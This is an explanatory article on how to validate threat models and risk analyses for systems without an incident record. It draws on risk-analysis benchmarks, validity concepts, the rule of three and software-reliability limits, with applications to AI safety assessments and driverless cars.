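# Validating a threat model when a system has no incident record

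## Threat models and the problem of a missing incident record

A threat model is an explicit account of how harm could come from a system. It identifies the people or things that could cause the harm, the steps that would lead to it, the barriers against it, and the assumptions behind the account. Engineers write threat models for chemical plants and aircraft, security staff write them for computer networks, and artificial intelligence (AI) developers write them for new models before release. They use these threat models to decide what to test, which safeguards to install, and whether to let the system operate.

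Most threat models are eventually checked against real incidents. If a refinery's threat model attributes leaks to corrosion and the accident log shows leaks after maintenance work, the operator knows what to revise. Some systems have no such log because they have never run, have run for years without a serious failure, or have not yet been attacked. Anyone checking the threat model of such a system must look for other evidence, and should do so before basing an analysis on the model.

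### The parts of a threat model

The term "threat model" comes from computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *threat modeling* defines the practice as a form of risk assessment that models both the attacking and the defending side of a piece of data, a host, a system or an environment. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) likewise reserves the term for cases where an adversary intends the harm, and treats threat modelling as one branch of the wider practice of risk modelling. The term can also cover accidents, which need no adversary, because an account of a possible accident has the same parts as an account of a possible attack and can fail in the same ways.

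A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a method of hazard analysis, add that harm need not follow every time. If a chemical plant releases a toxic cloud and the wind carries it away from everyone, the hazard has occurred but nobody has been harmed. Other writers use "hazard" for the source of danger itself, such as the ocean for a man in a rowboat, so a reader who moves between fields has to check which meaning is intended.

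A scenario is one particular chain of steps from a source to a harm. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, advises analysts to first write down what happens when all goes to plan. Every scenario is then a departure from that plan, which starts with an initiating event and continues until it reaches an end state. A threat model usually contains many scenarios. For example, "people without a security background build attack tools with a model's help" would be a threat model in the terms of *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, a 2024 guide from Irregular, a company that builds tests for AI models. One scenario within it is that a talented developer uses a language model to write ransomware and sells it to several criminals.

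A barrier is anything, technical or human, that should stop a scenario at a given step. Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, found no agreed definition across industries and proposed a broad one that includes physical and non-physical means of preventing or limiting damage. He uses the example of a fire at an oil and gas plant. Corrosion or a badly assembled flange, the joint between two pipes, can let hydrocarbons escape, which can then catch fire and kill people. Condition monitoring and inspection are barriers against corrosion, while the fitter's check of his own work, a third party's check and a leak test are barriers against a badly assembled flange. After a leak, shutting down the process limits the size of the release, disconnecting ignition sources prevents a fire, a deluge of water puts one out, and escape routes let people leave.

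Any part of such an account can be wrong while the rest is right. A model of Sklet's plant that lists corrosion but not the flange is missing a source, though everything it lists may be accurate. Developers make the same mistake with human sources when they identify the wrong actor, for example by expecting a state intelligence service and overlooking a lone programmer.

The steps can be wrong too. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from biological risk. A risk modeller might ask what dangerous knowledge an AI model absorbed in training. But models that accept very long inputs can also use knowledge they are given during use, which opens another path from the same source to the same harm.

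A subtler error is to count one barrier twice, for example by treating the third-party check and the checker's training as separate barriers. Sklet distinguishes barriers, which are functions with a direct and significant effect on the chain of events, from factors that only influence how well a barrier works, such as the checker's competence.

Leveson and Thomas have stakeholders name the losses that concern them before the analysis begins, then trace every later result to one or more of those losses. Their sample list ranges from loss of life to loss of customer satisfaction. If a loss is left off the list, the analysis will produce no findings about it, and the written results will look the same as if the system were safe from that loss.

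The assumptions are the hardest part to see because analysts often do not write them down. The handbook warns against assuming that the specification is correct or that operators will behave as expected. One of its examples is an aircraft that flies into the ground under full control. An analysis that covers only technical failures may omit this case because nothing on board has broken.

### Three questions, and the one that comes first

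Kaplan and his colleague John Garrick gave risk analysis its standard framework. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it happens. An answer takes the form of a list. Each line holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of lines:

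R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

They objected to the common practice of multiplying probability by consequence, because the product can be the same for a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance.

A threat model answers the first question by filling the scenarios column, and it determines which kinds of harm the consequences column will measure. The other two columns depend completely on the threat model, because an unlisted scenario has no row in which to enter a probability.

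The first question has the least method behind it. For probabilities, Kaplan could use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a degree of belief in light of evidence, and he held that two people with the same evidence must arrive at the same number. He claimed nothing similar for the list of scenarios. He told his audience that finding scenarios is "part science and a large part art".

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US assessment of nuclear accidents, argued, in Kaplan and Garrick's paraphrase, that a finite list of scenarios cannot cover an infinite reality, and they worried about whatever the analysts had failed to think of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this criticism of the method but denied that it counted against reactors in particular, since an analysis of any alternative would have the same weakness. They proposed adding an "other" category to the list and estimating its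 probability from the available evidence. This is an honest way to report the gap, but it helps less with designing a test or a barrier, because "other" does not specify any steps at which to place one.

### A correct calculation on a wrong model

Verification and validation are easy to confuse. Verification checks that the analysts carried out the analysis correctly on the threat model as given, while validation checks that the model represents the real threat well enough for the decision at hand. The standard for validation therefore depends on the decision, and a model too coarse for licensing a reactor may be good enough for choosing which of two pumps to inspect first.

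Kaplan and Garrick mention a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If anyone had asked him beforehand whether it was risky to reach inside, he would have said of course not. Suppose he had instead analyzed the risk methodically and found (the figures are invented) that the metal edge cuts his hand once in 500 openings and a wasp stings him once in 10,000. That makes 21 injuries per 10,000 openings, nearly all of them trivial. A colleague checks the list, the frequencies and the sum, and finds no mistake. The analysis passes verification even though it omits the snake. To find that omission, the colleague would have had to ask who else can open the mailbox and whether any of them bears the man a grudge.

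### Why validation comes before analysis

In Irregular's procedure for AI safety assessments, assessors name the decision that the tests will inform, model the threats and specify scenarios, work out which capabilities those scenarios require, and set the level at which each capability becomes dangerous, all before writing a test. Another framework, by Campos and colleagues, extends this process to safeguards with a risk model that links an acceptable level of risk to two thresholds. One is for a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a set of tasks, and the other is for how well the safeguards must work once the first threshold is reached. Campos and colleagues suggest, for instance, asking a panel of experts which cybersecurity task a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points.

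Each step depends on the one before. A developer's threat model might include only attackers who need help writing malware. The developer would then treat malware writing as the critical capability, and experts would set a threshold for it. If the AI model scored below that threshold, the developer would settle for light safeguards. The score would be accurate, but if it were easier to get into the company by sending an employee a persuasive message, no test would have covered that route.

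More testing of the same sort will not bring the gap to light. In the terms of Bayes' theorem, a result changes a belief only if it is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. A test of malware writing is as likely to come out clean when the threat model lacks the persuasion route as when no such route exists:

P(clean result | scenario missing) = P(clean result | nothing missing)

The result therefore does not change the probability that a scenario is missing. Adding barriers does not solve the problem either, because people design each barrier against a step they have foreseen. *Risk plus barriers = safety?* makes the related argument that barriers are necessary but basically reactive, and cannot guarantee safety by themselves.

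Touzet and colleagues found that much published work on AI risk chooses what to quantify based more on which measurements are available than on which scenarios matter. They insist that a capability score is an input to a risk model, never its output, because it contains no information about who would use the capability, against whom, or by what path.

Nobody can finish validating a threat model in advance, but it is still worth examining the model before the analysis begins, because each gap that surfaces late forces the team to revisit the thresholds, tests and safeguards it drew from the faulty part. Irregular concedes that defining every threat model beforehand is often unfeasible and recommends starting with a minimal set and refining it. Leveson and Thomas expect later steps of the analysis to turn up new hazards. Campos and colleagues schedule open-ended red teaming, in which testers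 explore a trained model without a fixed list of risks, to catch what the earlier modelling missed. Validation should therefore continue after the analysis begins.

Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers note in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis* that there is much less academic work on whether such analyses are valid than their wide use in industry would suggest. *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis* examined 151 articles published in the journal *Safety Science* between 2010 and 2019. It found no relationship between how often the articles considered validation and the stage of the system's life they dealt with. The sample shows no sign of extra care with systems that do not yet exist, even though experience cannot yet correct mistakes about them, but a null result of this kind cannot rule out a small difference.

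### Three ways to have no incidents

An incident record can be empty for quite different reasons, and the reason determines what an assessor can still learn.

A new system has no incident record because it has not yet operated, but other evidence about it may exist. To estimate how often a turbine will shut itself down at a given power plant, Kaplan and Garrick combine what engineers know of its design and operation, the plant's own history, and the history of similar turbines elsewhere. Before the plant opens, only its own history is missing. For a new AI model, knowledge of the design and experience with similar systems are also limited. Touzet and colleagues point out that historical data on AI are scarce and that developers have no blueprint of a model's internal logic, because they fit its structure to data through training rather than design it piece by piece.

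A system built never to fail can run for many hours without an incident. Campos and colleagues report that US aviation rules allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. A thousand aircraft that never landed would need more than a century to log that many hours, so a clean record is expected and only slowly separates a good design from a mediocre one. Operation does produce lesser events, such as parts wearing out, crews making mistakes and recovering, and one barrier failing while the next one holds.

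The third case is an adversary who has not yet acted. The lack of incidents reflects the adversary's choice, which can change suddenly. Years without an incident are weak evidence about an attacker who was waiting for a better tool. Failure rates from similar systems are also less useful than they are for turbines, because an attacker looks for the weakest barrier and can change plans after learning of a new one. Kaplan describes a Russian technique for finding scenarios that replaces the question of what could go wrong with "If I wanted to make something go wrong, how could I do it?" This question helps an analyst imagine how a turbine might fail, but an adversary asks it intending to act on the answer.

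The cases can overlap. An AI model about to be released is a new system, and if the worry is misuse, it also faces adversaries who have never had access to it.

### Evidence that can stand in

Several kinds of evidence can partly substitute for an incident record. Design-level evidence comes from a system's structure, physics, access rights and component tests, all of which engineers can examine before the system operates. Precursors are events that followed a scenario part of the way but stopped short of the harm, like the toxic cloud that the wind carried off. Structured expert judgement collects specialists' estimates under a fixed protocol that records their uncertainty and limits bias. A red team is a group of people or systems that acts as the adversary, which is the closest thing to a real attack that an assessor can arrange. Capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do something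 that a scenario requires, such as finding a software flaw. All of these methods start from someone's idea of what to examine, whom to ask or what to attack, so each can miss the same things as the threat model it is meant to check.

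## What it means for a threat model to be valid

A threat model can be valid in several senses, each of which calls for different evidence. Engineers may find a plant's threat model convincing even though it leaves out half the ways the plant can fail. Another threat model may list every important scenario but give each one the wrong probability. Psychologists faced a similar problem when they needed to show that a test measured what it was meant to measure, such as intelligence. They distinguished several kinds of validity, four of which also apply to threat models: face, content, construct and predictive validity.

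### Four kinds of validity

For example, a plant might store ammonia, a toxic gas, and unload it from trucks through a jointed metal arm. In one scenario in its threat model, the arm comes loose during unloading, ammonia escapes, nobody closes the valve in time, and the wind carries the gas to a village.

The threat model has face validity if people who know the plant find it believable. A shift supervisor might read the scenario and object that the valve closes by itself. This check is quick and catches gross mistakes, but it depends on what the readers already believe, so they may find a real danger far-fetched if none of them has met it.

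Content validity is the degree to which the threat model covers the sources, steps, barriers and losses that matter. At the ammonia plant, a reviewer would ask whether the gas also arrives by ship or pipeline, and whether the analysts considered maintenance as well as normal running. One real hazard missing from the list proves it incomplete, but Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) say in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* that no test can show a hazard list is complete.

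Construct validity concerns whether analysts' measures represent what they are meant to represent. For example, analysts might use the number of barriers to measure how unlikely a release is. That count could mislead them, because one strong barrier may stop more accidents than three weak ones. Engineers can check construct validity before the plant opens, for instance by testing the valve or comparing their gas-cloud model with field trials. The same issue arises when an AI developer uses a score on a set of hacking tasks to estimate a criminal's chance of breaking into a company.

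A threat model has predictive validity if events turn out as it implies, for example if arms come loose about as often as the analysts estimated. Checking this requires observed outcomes, and Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, call experimental validation of rare, severe risks "virtually impossible". Smaller events within a scenario may happen often enough to compare their observed and estimated frequencies, and Rae and colleagues found a few such comparisons for US nuclear plants and the space shuttle. But the nuclear analysts had used the observed outcomes in their larger risk calculations, so those outcomes were no longer an independent check on the totals.

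Without an incident record, an assessor can judge a threat model's face validity, find gaps in its content, and test parts of the construct. The assessor can check predictive validity only for components that fail often.

### Accurate numbers and honest numbers

Rae and colleagues report that the risk researchers Aven and Heide drew a further distinction. The numbers in a risk analysis can be valid in the sense that they are close to the underlying true risk, or in the sense that they adequately describe the assessor's own uncertainty.

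Suppose an analyst estimates that the unloading arm will come loose once in 10,000 years, and the true rate is once in 500. Her estimate is wrong by a factor of 20 under the accuracy criterion. To fault it under the uncertainty criterion, a critic would have to show that she misreported what she knew, perhaps by using data from a different type of arm without widening her range to allow for the difference.

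An assessor can apply the uncertainty criterion without any incidents, but it offers less protection, because the man with the rattlesnake in his mailbox could have satisfied it.

The error ranges in a threat model can look honest and still be too narrow, and comparing estimates from different analysts is one way to find out. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine et al., 2002) describes an early European exercise in which several teams estimated the reliability of the same system. Each team's error range was significantly narrower than the spread of estimates across the teams. If other competent analysts reach estimates well outside a team's range, that range probably understates the team's uncertainty.

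Aven and Heide themselves doubted that analysts could satisfy the accuracy criterion. They thought analysts were unlikely to satisfy it in practice when treating a probability as a long-run frequency. They ruled out satisfying it with the "probability of frequency" approach, in which analysts put a probability distribution over an unknown frequency. Pasman and Rogers trace that approach to Kaplan and Garrick.

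### The argument from disagreement

Rae and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from evidence about how analysts perform. Their subject is quantitative risk assessment, in which analysts attach numbers to the scenarios in a threat model and combine them into a total. Users of such assessments often claim, or imply, that the total is accurate enough to show whether a system meets a safety target. The case against this claim runs as follows:

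1. For a correct decision, the error in the total must be smaller than the gap between the estimate and the target. If an aircraft system may fail dangerously at most 1 × 10⁻⁶ times per flight hour, and analysts estimate 8 × 10⁻⁷, an error above 2 × 10⁻⁷ could let an unsafe system pass.
2. A method can be accurate only if it is precise, because it helps nobody to know that the right answer lies somewhere in a very wide band.
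3. A method can be precise only if it is reliable, meaning that different people who apply it get very similar results.
4. In benchmark exercises, teams with the same source data estimated the likelihood of the same event. Their answers commonly differed by more than three orders of magnitude, and by as many as six. (One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six is a factor of a million.)
5. Quantitative risk assessment is therefore not reliable, and so not accurate.

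Agreement between the teams would not have shown that they were right, because they might have shared a mistake. Rae and colleagues accept that studies of reliability can rebut a claim of accuracy but cannot confirm it.

*ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) describes a benchmark exercise that ran from 1988 to 1990 with 11 teams from several European countries. The teams' final results differed greatly. The organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail, so they set up a second exercise for that purpose, the ASSURANCE project of 1998 to 2001.

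In ASSURANCE, seven teams assessed a real ammonia store with a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, a ship terminal and a truck station. The teams read the same documents, visited the site, questioned the staff and agreed on common assumptions. Each team then listed the hazards and calculated the risk for its own scenarios and for 11 that all the teams shared. Finally, the teams broke their calculations into small parts to find where they differed.

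Estimates of how often the truck unloading arm would rupture or disconnect ranged from about once in 480 years to once in 6.7 million years, a factor of 14,000. The teams also disagreed about consequences. After the rupture of a ship's tank, the distance at which the gas would thin out to a set concentration was 65 metres by one calculation and 10 kilometres by another.

Lauridsen and colleagues report a spread of at most about four orders of magnitude for the frequency of a single scenario. The figure of six orders of magnitude covers several exercises, so it should not be read as typical of any one of them. The argument still holds with the smaller figure. Rae and colleagues cite a US study of five reactors in which the estimates for two were a factor of ten below the safety target, and a spread of four orders of magnitude also exceeds that margin.

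Much of the disagreement was about the threat model itself. In the scenario where the ammonia feed pipe ruptures, one team included 10 metres of pipe and another included 1,000. Some teams allowed for the hours when a pipe stood idle, while others ignored them. Teams also took different failure rates from the same database. When Lauridsen and colleagues graded the sources of uncertainty by importance, they put the definition of the scenario at the top. The teams could have removed part of the disagreement by writing their scenarios more precisely.

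The argument is weak at its third premise, which concerns different people applying the same method. The benchmark teams were free to choose their methods, so the exercises measured how consistent the profession was rather than how consistent a single method would be.

*Benchmark risk analysis models*, a comparison of five sets of tools available in the Netherlands, found that their results mostly agreed to within one order of magnitude. Dutch guidance manuals, known as the coloured books, prescribe much of the method, and the participants differed more where the guidance was less settled. Rae and colleagues had found no study that contradicted the benchmarks, but the Dutch comparison at least qualifies them, since analysts can become fairly reliable if they follow common rules.

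Teams that follow the same rules may produce similar threat models, but that does not make the models accurate. If five teams take the same failure rate from the same manual, they will agree on it whether or not it is right. AI developers who copied one another's lists of scenarios would agree for the same reason, and an assessor should not count their agreement as independent confirmation.

### What remains without an accurate total

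In 2004, the risk analyst George Apostolakis defended quantitative risk assessment against sceptics in the press. According to Rae and colleagues, he chose not to defend the total risk figure. He argued that quantifying risk helps people decide which scenarios deserve attention first, discuss risk, combine knowledge from different disciplines, and see where they need more research.

On this view, disagreement over totals is less damaging. Rae and colleagues grant that engineers could learn something about a system's safety from each of several very different models of it. They suggest that commissioning assessments from several analysts with different backgrounds might be cost-effective.

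ASSURANCE offers some support for the claim about priorities. Six of the seven teams calculated probabilities. Their numbers differed, but they largely agreed on which of the shared scenarios were the most likely, and all six ranked the catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely. The seventh team counted independent barriers instead and ranked the same rupture among the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute such reversals mainly to the fact that a barrier count ignores how strong each barrier is. This is a problem of construct validity, and the organisers found it by comparing analyses, without needing an accident. Because a ranking can depend on the method used, the agreement of six teams with similar methods is only moderate evidence that their ranking is right.

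Apostolakis's defence concedes a lot, because an analyst who cannot vouch for the total cannot assure a regulator that the risk of a death in the village is below one in a million per year, though she may still advise the plant's manager to improve the unloading arm before the refrigerated tank. When a system has no incident record, the decision is often whether to let it operate at all. A ranking of scenarios does not settle that, because even the lowest-ranked scenario may be too likely.

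The claim of usefulness also needs evidence. Practitioners believe that quantification helps, but Rae and colleagues found no controlled comparison with cheaper, non-numerical methods, so they consider its superiority neither proven nor refuted. They find it plausible that quantification is of some use, but think this is a poor defence of a slow and expensive technique. One measure they recommend is the number of distinct causal chains an analysis uncovers, which researchers can count before any accident. Researchers would need controlled conditions to tell whether the count reflects the method or the analyst's skill.

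Other researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence a safety argument deserves. This would be attractive when there is no outcome data, since the calculation needs only the argument and people's ratings of the evidence for it. Pasman and Rogers describe a study by Graydon and Holloway of 12 such techniques for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Graydon and Holloway found an example for every technique in which it gave an implausible answer. They concluded only that the techniques are imperfect, but a high confidence score cannot replace validation.

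### Reviewing how the analysts worked

If nobody can check the results of an analysis, reviewers can still check how the analysts reached them. Apostolakis relied on such review to separate good assessments from bad ones. To give reviewers a firmer basis for judgment than their own impressions, Rae and colleagues built a four-level maturity model that sorts flaws by how badly they undermine an assessment. An assessment qualifies for a level only if it has none of the flaws belonging to the levels below.

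At Level One, "unrepeatable", the record is so incomplete that no reader can reconstruct what the analysts did. At Level Two, "invalid", mistakes in the analysis create more uncertainty than the analysts set out to measure. At Level Three, "valid but inaccurate", the remaining mistakes may distort the result but are unlikely to dominate it. At Level Four, "accurate but challengeable", competent people can still disagree because the available data and science are inconclusive. Rae and colleagues add an ideal level above these, which no assessment can reach.

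The Level Two flaws make a useful checklist for a threat model because a reviewer can find nearly all of them without incident data. There are 36, in nine groups:

| Group | What a reviewer looks for |
|---|---|
| Source data | Analysts ignored available data, used unrealistic data, or made assumptions that conflict with known facts |
| Omissions | No natural disasters, human actions, software or organisational failures; only some operations, causal paths or outcomes |
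| Mismatch with reality | Analysts misunderstood the system, took its designed behaviour to be safe, or made false assumptions about detection and safeguards |
| Inaccuracy | Analysts applied a model wrongly or outside its valid range, or ignored groups, places and times with unusual risk |
| Inconsistency | Assumptions differ between parts of the analysis; unlike components appear as if they were identical |
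| Evaluation | Analysts misapplied the criteria for acceptable risk, left out alternatives, or ignored cumulative effects |
| Conclusions | The summary does not match the details, or the words do not match the numbers |
| Limitations | No account of uncertainty, of restrictions on validity, or of how assumptions affect the outcome |
| Conduct | No consultation of specialists or affected people; no peer review; unrealistic or contrived results; an answer to the wrong question |

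Some of these flaws are easy to see once someone looks. Rae and colleagues recall a report that declared a hazard acceptable because of a safeguard. The section it cited for details explained that the safeguard had been abandoned because of technical problems. Another assessment gave a probability of 10⁻⁷² that a mechanical containment system would fail when needed. Its analysts had assumed that twelve bolts would fail independently.

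To test their list, Rae and colleagues compared it with nine published peer reviews of risk assessments, on subjects from reactors to the space shuttle. All but two of the flaws appeared in at least one review. One exception was answering the wrong question, for instance because the scope was too narrow, a flaw that Rae and colleagues had seen in their own work. Nine reviews are too few to establish how often reviewers miss this flaw, but its absence from them is a concern for anyone validating a threat model. Rae and colleagues also warn that their list may lack flaws that peer review rarely or never detects, and they describe the maturity model as a hypothesis.

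Sadeghi's *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries* proposes a more specialised set of 15 tests for STPA, the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. STPA looks for danger in the interactions between a system's parts as well as in their failures. The tests check whether an STPA analysis is comprehensive, accurate and credible, and let a reviewer examine each step systematically. Comprehensiveness corresponds roughly to content validity, and credibility is close to face validity.

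STPA experts whom Sadeghi interviewed valued the clear guidance and found some of the additional tests interesting. Their approval gives the tests face validity, but it does not establish that analyses which pass them miss fewer hazards. Sadeghi acknowledges that the tests need further trials to confirm that they are useful in practice.

There was a practical reason to write such tests down, since Sadeghi found that researchers seldom validate their analyses and that practitioners struggle to do so because they lack clear guidance. Goerlandt and colleagues consider in their review whether validation methods are themselves effective. Rae and colleagues describe the evidence on expert review, the most common of these methods, as limited.

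### Consulting experts and checking the finished model

Experts can help build a threat model or review the finished one, and the two roles are easily confused. While analysts build the model, an operator can explain how drivers really connect the unloading arm, or a biologist can point out a missing step. This improves the model but does not validate it, because experts who helped write a threat model are likely to find it convincing and to overlook what they overlooked the first time. An independent check requires reviewers who had no part in the work and are free to reject the finished model. Rae and colleagues accordingly list failure to consult specialists and lack of peer review as separate flaws.

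Outside reviewers can also disagree widely. *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) describes an exercise in which participants reviewed a completed risk analysis of a Hungarian plant that handled sulphur dioxide and ethanol, with some details changed to disguise it. The participants came from new and prospective members of the European Union, and most represented safety regulators. They commented on the hazards, frequencies and consequences, and the organisers recalculated the risk with each reviewer's changes.

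Most reviewers accepted the list of hazards, but their opinions on the analysis as a whole varied at least as much as in the earlier exercises, where teams had started from scratch. For the worst scenario, the rupture of a rail tank wagon, the reviewers preferred a frequency about a hundred times higher than the original. The consultant who had supplied the original frequencies replied that some of the reviewers' values were quite unrealistic and probably had no support in existing data.

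The reviewers paid little attention to the assumption that operators would react to a leak within 20 minutes, although the organisers later found the total risk much more sensitive to reaction time than to other parameters. They were also notably unsure how to judge events that the original analysts had dismissed as unable to cause an accident, and a missing scenario could be among them. Fabbri and colleagues do not claim statistical significance for this small, mixed group, but their results are a reason to use several reviewers who work separately and to ask them specifically about what the analysts ruled out.

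AI companies have made few firm commitments to independent checks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from the framework by Campos and colleagues. Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. For risk identification, which includes building risk models, the median was 16%.

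Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who are employees but should be independent of the team whose work they examine. Even a perfect score on that criterion would not mean that outsiders had validated the threat model. The scores measure what companies promised in writing, so a company may check its threat models more or less thoroughly than its policy requires. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often put off specifying their safeguards, which limits what an outsider can assess before harm occurs. If a company does not disclose its scenarios and assumptions either, an outside reviewer can make only a Level One assessment and cannot tell whether the threat model is sound.

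## What an empty incident record proves

Suppose an ammonia plant has unloaded trucks for ten years and its log shows no release. The unloading arm and its valve may be as reliable as the threat model assumes. But the plant may have taken so few deliveries that even an unreliable arm would probably not have leaked. Or ammonia may have escaped without anyone noticing or writing it down. The log looks the same in all three cases, so an assessor also needs to know how many times the system could have failed and what share of failures would have been recorded.

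### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that one use does not affect the next. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *p*, using the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small and that ln(0.05) is about −3. If a plant has unloaded 300 trucks without a release, the upper bound is one release in 100 deliveries. A clean record therefore rules out only the rates at which we would have expected three or more failures.

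The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that it is not the probability that the system is good enough.

The best-known application is to driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, used the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million vehicle miles as its benchmark. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths do occur, estimating their rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

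It is now feasible to drive distances close to 275 million miles, though that distance is enough only if nobody dies along the way. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, reports that the company's cars had driven 220 million miles without a human driver by March 2026 and were adding more than 4 million miles a week. However, they drove those miles after going into service, so the total could not inform the decision to release them.

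A short record without incidents proves little about rare events. Waymo says human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injury over the 5.4 million miles it drove in Atlanta. A driver no safer than average would therefore have no such crash about 30% of the time (e^−1.2 ≈ 0.30), so a clean record in Atlanta alone would be weak evidence that Waymo is safer. The same miles are informative about more common events, such as crashes that set off an airbag. Waymo found 94% fewer of these than expected for human drivers, a statistically significant difference.

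The rule of three requires about three billion failure-free hours to support the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft would have to fly non-stop for some 340 years to accumulate those hours. Rae and colleagues make the same point about a plant whose analysts predict one accident in a million years. Forty years without an accident is negligible evidence for that prediction, and by the rule of three it excludes only rates above about one accident in 13 years.

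A clean record has an advantage over most other evidence because it covers causes that nobody listed, as long as the conditions of use would have triggered them. If the unloading arm has a weakness missing from the threat model, 300 deliveries still test for it.

The 3/n bound holds only if every failure reaches the log. If the log records only a share *d* of failures, 3/n bounds the rate of recorded failures, and the bound on all failures rises to 3/(d × n). Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that US crashes are underreported by 60%, which would make *d* 0.4 and the bound two and a half times as high. An operator can estimate *d* by staging harmless failures and counting how many appear in the log. For AI models, *d* is often unknown, and some incidents come to light only months later.

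Some failures are hard to recognise even in a complete recording. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that makes a car brake when it detects danger. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been a false alarm. To tell which, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked. Salako and Muhammad also found that records which count failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

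### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

Two papers from 1993 argued that no practical amount of testing can show that software meets targets like the one for aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

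Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how fast the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years, because frequent bugs show up early and the ones that remain are rare.

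The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Testers can calculate that rate from the failure rates of single versions instead of observing it, but only if the failures are independent. Two independent versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

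When the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. This is an objection to any threat model that multiplies the failure probabilities of several barriers to get a tiny total, because multiplying them assumes that the barriers fail independently.

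In Butler and Finelli's calculations, the one exception is a system that rarely receives input. If it receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to about 16 months. A flight control system may take ten inputs a second, so its test can't be shortened this way.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayes' theorem. Let λ be the unknown number of failures per hour. An observer who starts with no view about λ, in a particular technical sense, and then sees *t₀* hours without a failure, ends up with a belief about λ described by the density t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving a further *t* hours at a known rate is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the observer's belief gives

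P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If *t* equals *t₀*, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has about even odds of running for another 1,000. An observer would have to watch a system run for a billion hours without failure before giving it even odds of surviving another billion.

An observer who already trusts the system can conclude more from the same test, but almost all of the added confidence comes from that trust. In the simplest case, each hour of testing without a failure adds one hour to the period the system has a 50% chance of surviving. To reach a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the observer must have believed in 999,000 hours before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini accept such a belief only if it has a scientific foundation.

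The aircraft target is not needlessly strict either. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a system failing once in a billion hours would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They conclude that engineers who met such a target would know it only after a great deal of use. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also recognises that such reliability is difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

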